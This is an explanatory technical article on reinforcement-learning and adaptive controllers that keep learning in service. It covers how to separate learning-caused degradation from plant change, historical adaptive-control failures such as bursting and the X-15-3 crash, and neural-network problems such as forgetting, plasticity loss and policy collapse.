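# Reinforcement learning controllers that keep learning in the field: degradation under changing conditions, monitoring, safe exploration and rollback

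## What is a controller that keeps learning in the field, and what counts as degradation?

A controller is a device or program that steers a physical or computer system towards a goal by repeatedly measuring the system and acting on it. Thermostats, autopilots and software that distributes work among servers are all controllers. Most follow a rule that engineers set before installation. Some keep revising their rule while in use through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program adjusts its choices according to a numerical score of their results. This is attractive because equipment wears and seasons change, so a rule that suited a machine in its first month may suit it badly in its thirtieth. But the updates can also make a working controller worse, and from the outside this looks much like a decline caused by changing conditions.

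### The feedback loop

Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant. In building heating, for example, thermometers act as the sensors and measure the room temperature. The controller compares this with the setpoint, the temperature the occupants want, and sends a command to an actuator, the valve that lets hot water into the radiators. The rooms warm or cool, and the thermometers measure the temperature again. Engineers call this a loop because each action changes the measurement on which the next action depends.

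The baseline controller, the trusted one that the learner replaced or supplements, usually has a conventional design such as PID or model predictive control. A PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) sets its output to a weighted sum of the present error, the error accumulated so far and the error's rate of change. PID controllers dominate the layer of industrial automation that holds variables at their setpoints, but their weights are hard to tune when the plant varies with time, according to *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025). Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the plant. At every step it computes the sequence of actions it predicts will perform best, applies the first one, then measures the plant again and repeats the calculation. A reinforcement learning policy,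 by contrast, is an explicit function from the plant's state to an action, whose parameters are adjusted gradually according to observed performance (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025, *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*).

### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning describes the plant as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states s (room temperature, water temperature, hour of the day), a set of actions a (valve positions), a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R(s, a) that scores each step, for instance by deducting points for discomfort and fuel. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In an example from Bloor and colleagues, a small chemical process starts at a medium temperature. The action "high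 coolant" leads to a low temperature with probability 90 per cent, and a disturbance leaves the temperature unchanged in the other 10 per cent of cases. The process is stationary as long as these probabilities stay the same, even though individual outcomes vary. The plant has changed if, for instance, the action begins to fail one time in three instead of one in ten.

A policy, written π, is the rule that picks an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, from the state. In much current work it is a neural network, and learning means altering the network's parameters. The aim is to maximise the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

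G = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

The discount factor γ determines how many steps ahead rewards still carry much weight. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates that this horizon is about two seconds when γ = 0.95 and the controller takes a step every tenth of a second. A controller for a building, which takes hours to warm, needs longer steps or a γ much closer to 1.

The value function V(s) is the return to expect from state s under a given policy. Many learners estimate it from experience. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, they apply

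V(s) ← V(s) + η [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)].

The bracketed term is the gap between what the step revealed and the old estimate, and the step size η sets how far one observation shifts that estimate. Reiter and colleagues note that convergence proofs for such rules typically assume that the step size shrinks to zero. That assumption is reasonable if the plant doesn't change, but if it does, a vanishing step size effectively stops the controller from learning the changes.

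Learning also requires exploration, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain. The simplest method, ε-greedy, usually takes the action with the best estimated value, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one. A bad random action wastes a little computing time in a simulator, but on a running furnace it can ruin a batch of product or the furnace itself.

The controller records the state, action, reward and next state at each step. On-policy methods learn from records that the current policy produced. Off-policy methods keep records in a replay buffer and can also learn from those that earlier or other policies produced. Reusing records reduces the number of interactions needed with the real system, and *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses this advantage. But if the plant changes, old records may no longer match its current condition.

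### Frozen, retrained or still learning

A learning controller contains a fast feedback loop and a slow loop that changes the policy's parameters. Deployed controllers differ in when the slow loop runs.

With a frozen policy, the slow loop stops at installation. In the position paper *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call this "train-then-fix" and argue that controllers should keep learning wherever a reward signal is still available after deployment. Their examples of train-then-fix include the policies that steered stratospheric balloons and those that controlled the plasma in a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. Periodic retraining restarts the slow loop on a schedule or when performance falls below a set threshold. Performance then declines between retrainings and jumps at each one. In continuous online learning, the slow loop keeps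 running while the controller operates the real plant, updating the parameters based on the rewards the controller receives. The ride-hailing company Lyft put a matching algorithm of this kind into service in 2021.

The line between retraining and continuous learning is blurry in practice. Cursor Tab, a program that suggests code to programmers, collects responses to its current model and uses them to train an updated one, in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. This is retraining, but it happens often enough to come close to continuous learning.

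A frozen policy can still adapt its behaviour. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys policies that take a record of recent interaction as an extra input, so their behaviour changes with circumstances while their parameters stay fixed. Such a policy has no updates that could damage it, but stale entries in the record can still lead to wrong actions. Updating controllers in service is much older than deep learning. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes adaptive control as also adjusting a controller's parameters online, traditionally within a model structure that the engineers know beforehand.

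### When the plant changes

An ordinary Markov decision process has one transition function and one reward function for all time. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) defines a non-stationary process by its states, actions, decision times t = 1, 2, … and, for each t, a transition function p_t(s′ | s, a) and a reward function r_t(s, a, s′). Fixing t gives an ordinary Markov decision process, which the paper calls the snapshot at that time. The best policy generally varies with time as well.

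A changing process can also be treated as stationary by adding a clock to the state. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes this equivalence precise. It does not help a learner much because, as Lecarpentier and Rachelson point out, nothing can explore along the time axis. A controller can revisit a room temperature but not a past day. The equivalence does suggest, however, that some apparent changes are only the result of a missing measurement. Without an outdoor thermometer, a building seems to lose heat at a different rate every day. Once the outdoor temperature is measured, those differences can be explained by the building being in different states.

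Either function can change alone. New insulation alters the transitions, while a new fuel tariff alters only the rewards. In *NS-Gym*, a software toolkit that adds changes to standard simulated control problems, Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask four questions about any change: what changes, how it changes, whether the controller can detect it, and whether the controller can know the new value. The last two deserve more attention than they usually get. A controller that is told of a fault and its size has a far easier problem than one that must infer the fault from falling rewards, so success with that information is weak evidence that a controller will succeed without it.

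Changes are usually classified by their timing. An abrupt change happens between one step and the next, as when a robot loses a limb. Coursey and colleagues simulated a running robot that loses its front or back leg and later gets it back, with a change every million time steps. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) represents such a plant as a sequence of fixed transition and reward functions, with a switching time between each consecutive pair.

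Conditions can also change gradually, with no distinct moment of change, as when the catalyst in a chemical reactor loses activity or the joints of a robot arm loosen. Lecarpentier and Rachelson handle this case by bounding the speed of change. They assume a constant L_r such that the rewards for the same step at times t and u differ by at most L_r · |t − u|, and a second constant that bounds the change in transition probabilities in the same way. Some restriction like this is necessary because, as *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* observes, an environment that changes arbitrarily gives no consistent signal to learn from.

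A recurring change brings old conditions back. The example in that review is an automated taxi that drives through the morning rush, the lunch hour and the evening rush every day. Similarly, a heating controller operates through winter every year. Earlier learning stays useful when conditions recur, so a heating controller that overwrites its winter policy in July will perform worse in November.

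The controller's own actions can cause change with any of these timings. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) call such change active, change from outside passive, and a combination of the two hybrid. In their example, a robot does a daily task by either walking, for a reward of 8, or running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which lowers the next day's reward for both gaits by a small percentage. Running earns a higher reward on any single day, so a learner that attributes the wear to outside causes will run every day and make the damage worse. If each day of running lowers the rewards by 5 per cent, then after five days the reward is 7.7 for running and 6.2 for walking, while a robot that had always walked would still earn 8.

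### Splitting degradation in two

Let J_t(π) stand for the performance of policy π in the conditions at time t: the return to expect from running π in the snapshot at that moment. Chandak and colleagues define the same quantity period by period. Write π_0 for the policy at installation and π_t for the policy that learning has produced by time t. Degradation is the fall from the first score to the present one, J_0(π_0) − J_t(π_t). Now subtract and add J_t(π_0), the score that the original policy would get today:

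J_0(π_0) − J_t(π_t) = [J_0(π_0) − J_t(π_0)] + [J_t(π_0) − J_t(π_t)]

The first bracket measures the loss that a frozen policy would have suffered from the change in conditions. The second measures the loss due to learning, with the conditions held fixed, and is negative when learning has helped.

Suppose a heating controller scored 100 in its first month, on a scale that combines comfort and fuel use. Several winters later, the boiler has aged and the controller scores 70. The original policy would now score 80, and the baseline controller 75. Of the 30-point drop, 20 points come from the change in the environment and 10 from learning, which has put the controller below a baseline it would otherwise still beat. Restoring the original parameters would recover 10 points and switching to the baseline would recover 5, but neither would recover the 20 points lost to the aging boiler.

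Let the learner score 90 instead, with everything else as before.

| Learner's score now | Total fall | Due to the environment | Due to learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 100 − 80 = 20 | 80 − 70 = 10 |
| 90 | 10 | 100 − 80 = 20 | 80 − 90 = −10 |

Learning has now recovered half of the performance lost as the boiler aged. If an operator saw the score fall from 100 to 90, blamed the updates and restored the original parameters, the score would fall another 10 points, to 80.

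A chart of reward over time shows the combined effect of changing conditions and learning, but not how much each contributed. Suppose reward drops from 100 to 70. Learning caused none of the drop if the original policy would also have scored 70 without updates, and all of it if that policy would still have scored 100. Learning can also do harm while reward stays flat. If a mild winter would have raised the original policy's score to 110 but the learner stays at 100, the updates have lowered reward by 10 points.

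The missing number is J_t(π_0), which can't be measured directly while another policy is running the plant. Finding it means answering what Chandak and colleagues call a counterfactual question: how would another policy have performed in the same conditions? Logged data can give an estimate if the running policy has tried the original policy's likely actions often enough. Otherwise, the original policy has to run the plant again for a while. Lyft did something similar when it alternated between matching policies in live service to measure the difference.

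J_t(π_t) is an expectation, so measuring it requires averaging over a period of time. Run and Ding warn that averages hide what happens around a change. Two controllers can have the same average return even if one recovers immediately and the other fails badly after every change but does well in between. The period must be long enough to smooth out noise but short enough that conditions don't change, and on a slow plant there may be no such period.

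Part of the difference in the first bracket may be impossible for any controller to recover, since no policy will get the original 100 out of a worn boiler. A different measure, dynamic regret, is the shortfall against the best policy for each moment. If the reward function has changed, for example because of a new fuel tariff, the two scores in the first bracket use different scales. The second bracket avoids this problem because both of its scores use today's scale.

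The split is least reliable where the controller's own actions change the plant, because J_t(π_0) is the original policy's score in today's plant, including any wear the learner has caused. In the robot example, suppose the original policy walks and the learnt one runs. After five days of running, the total fall is 8 − 7.7 = 0.3. The first bracket is 8 − 6.2 = 1.8 and the second is 6.2 − 7.7 = −1.5. The split therefore attributes a loss of 1.8 points to the environment and a gain of 1.5 to learning, but a robot that had kept walking would have lost nothing. Detecting this error requires comparing whole histories, for instance with a twin machine or a simulation that the original policy has run from the first day.

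## How did earlier adaptive controllers go wrong?

Engineers working on adaptive control, the older way of adjusting a controller's parameters online, knew decades before deep reinforcement learning that learning could ruin a working controller. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the field's early motivation to the autopilots of the 1950s. A fast aircraft flies in such a wide range of speeds and air densities that one fixed set of parameters may suit only a small part of it. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, considers some practitioners' distrust of adaptive control justified, because several methods had hidden flaws that usually appeared as unexpected instability.

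### Learning at the speed of the loop

An adaptive controller, like a reinforcement learner, combines a fast control loop with slower learning. Changes in the plant add a third time scale. In an aircraft, the loop corrects errors within a second or so, while the plant changes as the aircraft burns fuel or climbs into thinner air. Designers want learning to be much slower than the loop and much faster than changes in the plant. If learning lags behind the plant, the controller's parameters are always out of date. If learning is as fast as the loop, the two interfere with each other, which is how one of the oldest adaptive algorithms failed.

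Whitaker and colleagues published that algorithm, now called the MIT rule, in 1958. It relies on a reference model, a calculation of how the plant ought to respond to a command. The error e is the plant's output minus the reference model's output. The rule changes a controller parameter θ at the rate

dθ/dt = −η e ∂e/∂θ,

where η sets the speed of learning. This is gradient descent on e²/2, so θ moves in the direction that should make the error smaller. But the calculation of ∂e/∂θ treats θ as constant, which is roughly true only while learning is slow.

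Suppose the controller multiplies a constant command r by θ, and the plant passes the result through two lags of one second each. The right value of θ is 1. Once the reference model has settled, ∂e/∂θ is close to r, and the parameter error x = θ − 1 obeys

x‴ + 2x″ + x′ + ηr²x = 0.

The solutions die away only if ηr² is less than 2. With η = 1 and a command of 1, θ settles at its correct value. With a command of 2, ηr² is 4, and θ swings around 1 more and more widely. This happens because the lags make the error reflect the values θ had a second or two earlier, so a fast rule keeps correcting after θ has passed the correct value. An engineer who tested only small commands would have missed this instability. Annaswamy and Fradkov likewise explain, in general terms, that the rule can become unstable when there is enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter.

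From the 1960s, researchers used Lyapunov's method to design adaptive controllers. They defined a quantity that combines the tracking error with the error in the parameters, then chose a parameter update that keeps this quantity from growing. This gave adaptive control its first stability proofs, which assumed that engineers knew the form of the plant's equations and lacked only the numbers in them.

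### Bursting

A controller can track its setpoint perfectly with the wrong parameters, and this makes bursting possible. In bursting, a controller that has run quietly for a long time suddenly oscillates violently, recovers, and later does it again. Anderson explains the phenomenon with a plant that has one input u and one output y:

dy/dt + cy = bu.

The number b measures how strongly the input acts, and c how quickly the output decays without it. The controller knows neither, so it works with estimates b̂ and ĉ. The designers want the output to approach the setpoint r at speed d, and the controller therefore applies

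u = −ky + (d/b̂)r, with k = (d − ĉ)/b̂.

If the estimates are right, substituting this into the plant's equation gives dy/dt = −d(y − r). Deviations from the setpoint then shrink as e^(−d·t). Engineers call −d, the coefficient of t in the exponent, the closed-loop pole. Deviations die out if the pole is negative and grow if it is positive.

When the setpoint stays constant, the output settles, dy/dt becomes zero, and the plant's equation reduces to cy = bu. The measurements then determine only the ratio y/u = b/c, so the estimates b̂ = λb and ĉ = λc fit them perfectly for any nonzero λ. Measurement noise keeps changing the estimates slightly. The learner corrects changes in their ratio because these cause prediction errors, but a change in λ alone causes no error and goes uncorrected, so the two estimates drift in proportion.

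The actual closed loop depends on the true b and c as well as on k. Its pole is

−(c + bk) = −[c + (d − λc)/λ] = −d/λ.

With b = c = 1 and d = 5, the drift has these effects:

| λ | Both estimates | Feedback gain k | Closed-loop pole | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | −5 | As intended |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 24 | −25 | Five times faster than intended |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −11 | +10 | Deviations grow |

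If time is in seconds, a deviation in the last row of the table grows tenfold every 0.23 seconds. But y = r is an equilibrium for every λ in the table, so a chart of the output shows almost nothing until the burst begins. A real plant would probably burst before λ reached zero, because the gain k grows without limit as λ shrinks towards zero, and a high gain causes oscillation in any plant with small delays that the equation leaves out.

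The burst then ends on its own, because once y and u swing widely, dy/dt is no longer zero and the measurements contain enough information to determine b and c separately. The estimates return to λ ≈ 1 and the loop settles. Once the output is constant again, the measurements no longer determine b and c separately, and the drift restarts.

Persistent excitation is the condition that rules this out: the input must vary enough for the learner to identify every parameter it estimates. To state it for this plant, put the signals that multiply c and b into a vector φ = (−y, u). There must be a window length T and a number α > 0 such that, for every starting time t,

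∫ φφᵀ ds ≥ αI, integrated from t to t + T,

where I is the identity matrix. In words, every possible change to the parameters must have a visible effect in every window. With y and u both constant at 1, the matrix φφᵀ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the zero belongs to the direction (1, 1), which raises both estimates equally. That is the direction of the drift. The requirement covers every window, so a thorough test at installation does not satisfy it.

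### Rohrs's counterexample

In the bursting example the equation is right and only its numbers are wrong. In 1982 Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed what happens when the equation itself leaves something out. Their adaptive controller assumed a plant of the kind above, dy/dt + y = 2u. The simulated plant also had faster dynamics, so that its full equation was

y‴ + 31y″ + 259y′ + 229y = 458u.

The two equations nearly agree for slow signals, but they differ in stability under feedback u = −ky. The assumed plant is stable for every positive k, while the full plant is stable only if 229 + 458k < 31 × 259, or k below about 17. A gain of 20 or 200 is therefore stable in the controller's model but makes the full plant unstable.

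Rohrs and colleagues found two ways to push the gain past the limit. One was a sinusoidal command at 16.1 radians per second (about 2.5 cycles per second). At that frequency the plant's output lags half a cycle behind its input, so corrections arrive with the wrong sign. The other was a small persistent disturbance at the output, which slowly raised the gain until the loop became unstable. The disturbance could be constant or have any frequency, and almost all real sensors have such errors.

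Anderson describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. It failed to do that, but it showed how much the stability proofs had assumed. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, researchers responded in two ways. Some kept the update law and required persistently exciting commands. Others changed the law so that disturbances could no longer make the parameters drift away.

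Anderson also reviews the more general difficulty that a model identified from data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers. For Rohrs's plant, the simple equation is a fair description at k = 4 but dangerous to rely on at k = 20. An update based on it can therefore move the controller to a setting where the reason for the update no longer holds.

### The X-15-3 crash

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space. One of the three built, the X-15-3, had Honeywell's MH-96 adaptive controller. The MH-96 adjusted its gain, the strength of its response to an error in the rate of rotation, without estimating the aircraft's parameters. It raised the gain until the control surfaces began to tremble slightly, a sign that the control loop was close to instability, and lowered it if the trembling exceeded a threshold. A filter picked out the frequency band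 in which the trembling was expected.

This scheme had a good record. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that in 65 flights, two persistent failures affected performance, and the pilot noticed only one of them. NASA's reliability models predicted 200 hours between failures for the adaptive system, the MH-96, against 100 for the fixed-gain system in the other two aircraft. Pilots rated the two systems about equally in most phases of flight and preferred the MH-96 in thin air and during re-entry. But the report also found that the gain was away from its intended value most of the time, usually without consequences. On two flights, large commands drove the actuators to their speed limit and the pilot briefly lost control of roll.

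On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 on a planned climb to about 76 kilometres. According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment sent electrical noise through the X-15-3 one minute after release from its carrier aircraft. Some of this noise fell within the filter's band, so the MH-96 reduced its gains as it would have if the control surfaces were trembling.

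Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, use the flight data to explain why that mattered. In the lower atmosphere, even the minimum gain gave acceptable handling, but at high altitude the aircraft needed small rocket thrusters to hold its attitude. The system switched these on when the average gain rose above 90 per cent and off when it fell below 60 per cent. The thrusters were therefore off for most of the flight outside the atmosphere, and no cockpit indicator showed this. Adams switched to manual thrusters, apparently misread a display that had two modes, and turned the aircraft until it was flying sideways. It entered a spin at about 73 kilometres.

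The gains rose to their maximum during the spin because the pilot's large commands and the fast rotation masked the trembling that would normally have lowered them. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 37 kilometres, diving upside down into thickening air. The control surfaces became more effective there, so the gains should have fallen, but they stayed high. At 10:34:37 the tail surfaces, which controlled both pitch and roll, began to swing back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, and Adams lost control of both. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams was killed.

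In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96 in 2008. They represented the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, spun, and developed the oscillation in the adaptive gain. They conclude that the fault took the aircraft too far from the dynamics assumed in the design for gain adjustments to compensate. A modern adaptive controller with a stability proof recovered from the same fault. They infer that with such a controller, all of the programme's roughly 200 flights would have ended safely.

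That inference goes well beyond the simulation. The 80 per cent loss is an assumption, while the telemetry that Thompson and Welsh analysed points to disturbed gains and disarmed thrusters. The simulation also failed to reproduce the recovery from the spin, which preceded the fatal oscillation. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) describes a controller that accounts for limits on how far the surfaces can move, but in the real accident the surfaces had reached the limit on how fast they could move.

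Barshi and colleagues attribute the accident to causes at several levels. Managers had not required environmental tests of the experiment, and ground controllers kept reassuring the pilot despite signs of malfunction. But the MH-96 produced the oscillation that broke the aircraft apart, and switching the system off would probably have prevented the breakup. Thompson and Welsh likewise do not blame adaptation alone, but write that it "cannot be absolved" because it was supposed to work under exactly these practical conditions.

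The reliability record is compatible with all this because it counts broken components, and Thompson and Welsh observe that the system functioned as designed on the last flight. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the accident the only one in aerospace flight to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. That is only partly reassuring, because crews have rarely flown with such systems. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that the adaptive controller planned for the Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15. But Orr and VanZwieten, in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, rule out many adaptive methods for high-risk vehicles because the methods' stability analysis is either intractable for complex models or incompatible with certification requirements.

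### Remedies and what they cost

Adding excitation, a small varying signal superimposed on the controller's commands, addresses the cause of bursting because the measurements then always distinguish b from c. However, the signal also keeps the plant from ever quite settling. A weak signal helps little, since the information about λ grows with the square of the signal's amplitude, so halving the amplitude leaves a quarter of the information. Rohrs's counterexample shows that the signal must also stay at frequencies where the model is accurate.

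The other remedies restrain the learner without improving the information it receives. A dead zone suspends learning while the error is below a threshold, on the grounds that an error this small is probably noise. This stops drift if the threshold exceeds the noise, but the controller also ignores real errors below the threshold. Paredes Salazar and Goel (2026), in *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression*, point out that an ordinary dead zone reacts to the error at each instant. A vibration passes through zero twice in every cycle, so the dead zone switches learning off and on even when the vibration is large.

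Leakage adds a term that continually pulls the parameters towards a chosen value θ₀:

dθ/dt = (usual update) − σ(θ − θ₀).

The constant σ sets the strength of the pull towards θ₀. The pull keeps the parameters from drifting away when the data carry no information about them, but it also biases the estimates when the data are informative. Textbook versions often use θ₀ = 0, which would fail badly in the bursting example because it would draw both estimates towards zero, where k becomes infinite. A leak towards trusted values, such as those measured at installation, avoids this problem but slows the response when the plant changes.

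Projection confines the parameters to a set that engineers consider plausible. Suppose both estimates in the example must stay between 0.5 and 2. Then λ does too, and the pole stays between −10 and −2.5, a safe range. But engineers have to know those bounds in advance. If wear reduces the true b to 0.2, projection prevents the controller from learning that value.

Switching adaptation off stops drift completely while it is off, but deciding when to do so is difficult. Paredes Salazar and Goel (August 2026) base the decision on the root mean square of the vibration, a measure of its size averaged over recent samples. Learning stops when this value falls below a threshold and resumes if it rises back above it. They tested the rule on a half-metre aluminium beam. One shaker vibrated the beam 20 times a second while another, under adaptive control, acted to cancel the motion at the tip. The controller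 had 30 adjustable coefficients, the threshold was 0.05 millimetres, and the average covered about ten samples, or one cycle of the vibration.

With uninterrupted learning, the controller first suppressed the vibration, but then its coefficients drifted and the suppression deteriorated, both in simulation and on the real beam. With the stopping rule, the coefficients stayed steady and the vibration stayed low. This is unusually direct evidence that learning caused the degradation, since the disturbance did not change during the run. However, the tests covered only one beam and one frequency, and compared the rule only with uninterrupted learning. The simulation was tuned to provoke drift, and a proof that the coefficients stay bounded under broader conditions is left to future work. The rule also needs a threshold that the controller can reach, because learning never stops if noise alone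 keeps the measured vibration above 0.05 millimetres.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning controllers have almost the same excitation problem as earlier adaptive controllers. In 1960 Alexander Feldbaum argued that a controller of an uncertain plant must both probe the plant and act cautiously, an idea called dual control. Annaswamy and Fradkov identify this with the trade-off between exploration and exploitation in machine learning. A policy that holds a furnace at its setpoint collects data from a very narrow range of temperatures and actions. Each update can shift its estimates outside that range, and no measurements correct them. High reward in calm conditions is therefore weak evidence that the policy will still handle a disturbance.

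The lesson about speed applies to how much the policy changes while the plant is still responding. By that measure, a learner that makes a thousand tiny updates a minute may adapt more slowly than one that makes a single large update every hour. The X-15 accident shows that the learning signal can also fail. Within a few minutes, electrical noise wrongly lowered the gain, and large commands then masked the signal that should have lowered it. A reward computed from a faulty sensor, or recorded while an actuator is at its limit, can mislead a reinforcement learner in the same way.

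The proofs mostly do not carry over to reinforcement learning. A typical Lyapunov argument in adaptive control needs a known model structure, parameters that multiply measurable signals, and an error signal that indicates which way to correct them. It usually also needs the sign of the input's effect (b in the example). Even the vibration controller, which needs no explicit model of the beam, requires that sign and some facts about the plant's delay and structure. A neural-network policy has parameters that act nonlinearly, and its reward scores a result without indicating how the action should have differed. Many methods also learn from their own value estimates, so the learning target changes as those estimates change. As a result, the quantity that could never grow in the original proof may grow here.

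Persistent excitation's guarantee that parameters converge to their true values fails for neural networks, because different parameters can produce the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the parameters but not the output for any input. Varied data can at best determine the network's behaviour in the conditions it has encountered.

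Projection can still be applied to a neural network, but it no longer ensures stability. In the two-parameter example, one line of algebra shows that every permitted value gives a stable loop, but no such check is practical for a network with millions of parameters. The stopping rule transfers most easily because it needs only a measurement of performance, and it would also halt damage specific to neural networks. However, it keeps whatever parameters the learner has when it stops, including any drift that has not yet affected the output.

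## How does continued training damage a neural-network controller?

A neural-network controller can lose skill through training alone, even when the plant it controls never changes. The signs an operator sees depend on the mechanism. Forgetting, for example, lowers the reward only when old conditions return, and a faulty reward signal can hide the damage completely. Almost all the evidence comes from simulated robots and video games, where experimenters can run hundreds of millions of steps and repeat them with different random numbers. However, a policy has also collapsed on real equipment at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva.

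### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of skill in earlier conditions after training on newer ones. It happens because all conditions share the same parameters, while each update reduces the error only on the data in hand. A policy with two parameters is enough to show it. Suppose a heating controller opens its valve by the fraction

u = w₁ + w₂x,

where x is 1 in winter and 0 in summer. The right opening is 0.8 in winter and 0.1 in summer, so w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.7 would suit both seasons. But winter training determines only the sum of the two, and it might end with both at 0.4. In summer the output depends on w₁ alone, and training lowers it to 0.1. When winter returns, the valve opens to 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 instead of 0.8, and the rooms stay cold until the controller has relearnt the difference.

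Reward stays high all summer and drops on the first cold day, which looks like a sudden fault in the plant. Engineers can catch the problem earlier by keeping some winter records and regularly computing the current policy's output for them. In the example, the computed winter opening falls from 0.8 to 0.5 while the summer reward is still high. The controller may also forget how to stay within a safety limit that the plant rarely approaches.

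### Plasticity loss

Plasticity loss is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things after long training. A controller that has only forgotten how to operate in winter can relearn it, but one that has lost plasticity learns every new condition slowly or not at all. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), DQN and Rainbow, two algorithms that learn the values of actions, lost their ability to learn in a continual setting. A different activation function reduced this loss but did not stop new learning from interfering with what the network had already learned, which is evidence that plasticity loss and forgetting are separate problems.

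*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (Rosseau, Müller and Nowé, 2026) defines plasticity as the share of avoidable error that a network eliminates within a fixed training budget, averaged over possible tasks. Engineers could therefore test a controller for lost plasticity by training a copy of its network and a freshly initialised network on the same new task in simulation. If 1,000 updates remove 80 per cent of the avoidable error in the fresh network but only 30 per cent in the copy, the controller has lost plasticity.

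Most studies rely on cheaper internal measurements, such as a count of dormant units. Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an activation function. The common ReLU function outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If training pushes a unit's sum below zero for every input, its output and its gradient both become zero, and gradient updates no longer change its incoming weights. Let m_i be the average absolute output of unit i over a batch of inputs, and m̄ the average of these values over the n units in the layer. Then

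dormant-unit ratio = (number of units with m_i / m̄ < τ) / n.

*Calibrated Partial Resets* (McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah, 2026) sets the threshold τ at 0.1. If four units have average outputs of 2.0, 1.5, 0.45 and 0.05, the layer's average is 1.0, only the last unit falls below the threshold, and the ratio is 25 per cent. The ratio compares units with one another, so it misses a decline that they all share. It also misses the opposite fault, where a ReLU unit is active for nearly every input and so acts as a linear sum.

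Growing weights are another warning sign, because they can lower the effective learning rate. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) explain this effect in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* for networks whose output stays the same when all weights grow by the same factor, which is roughly true of networks with normalisation layers. For a learning rate η and weights θ, the effective rate is η/‖θ‖² with plain gradient descent and η/‖θ‖ with Adam, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. If the weights double in size, the effective rate falls to a quarter with plain gradient descent and to a half with Adam. Lyle and colleagues raise it again from time to time to help the network overwrite features learnt from early data. The increase has to be temporary because fine adjustments need a low rate.

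A falling rank means that a layer's units have become redundant. To measure rank, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, put a layer's outputs for many inputs into a matrix and count how many of the largest singular values are needed to reach 99 per cent of the sum of all the singular values. If 100 units rise and fall together, the count is close to 1, and later layers receive almost the same signal in situations that call for different actions. Rosseau and colleagues describe a related imbalance in how strongly the network's output responds to an update. If one direction of change in the output responds 100 times as strongly as another, a step small enough to be stable in the first makes only 1 per cent as much progress in the second.

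Gradients are harder to interpret because small gradients are normal once a network fits its data well. They indicate lost plasticity only if the error remains large.

### Policy collapse and the ant experiments

Policy collapse is a large and lasting fall in performance during continued training. Dohare and colleagues, in their *Nature* paper, studied it in a simulated ant-like robot that earns reward for moving forwards. They trained the robot with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard on-policy method that discourages large changes in the probability of any action during an update. The friction between the robot's feet and the floor changed every 2 million steps. On average over 100 runs, PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse.

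A second experiment kept the friction constant for 50 million steps. Average performance rose for about 3 million steps, then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had become dormant, its rank had fallen and its weights had grown. The plant had not changed, so continued training caused the whole decline.

Dohare and colleagues point out that performance in reinforcement learning depends on two abilities, learning from data and producing informative data. To test the first separately, they also trained networks on a long series of equally difficult image-classification tasks, where the network has no influence on its data. Networks that reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks had lost much of their ability to learn by the 2,000th task, and some ended up less accurate than a linear classifier.

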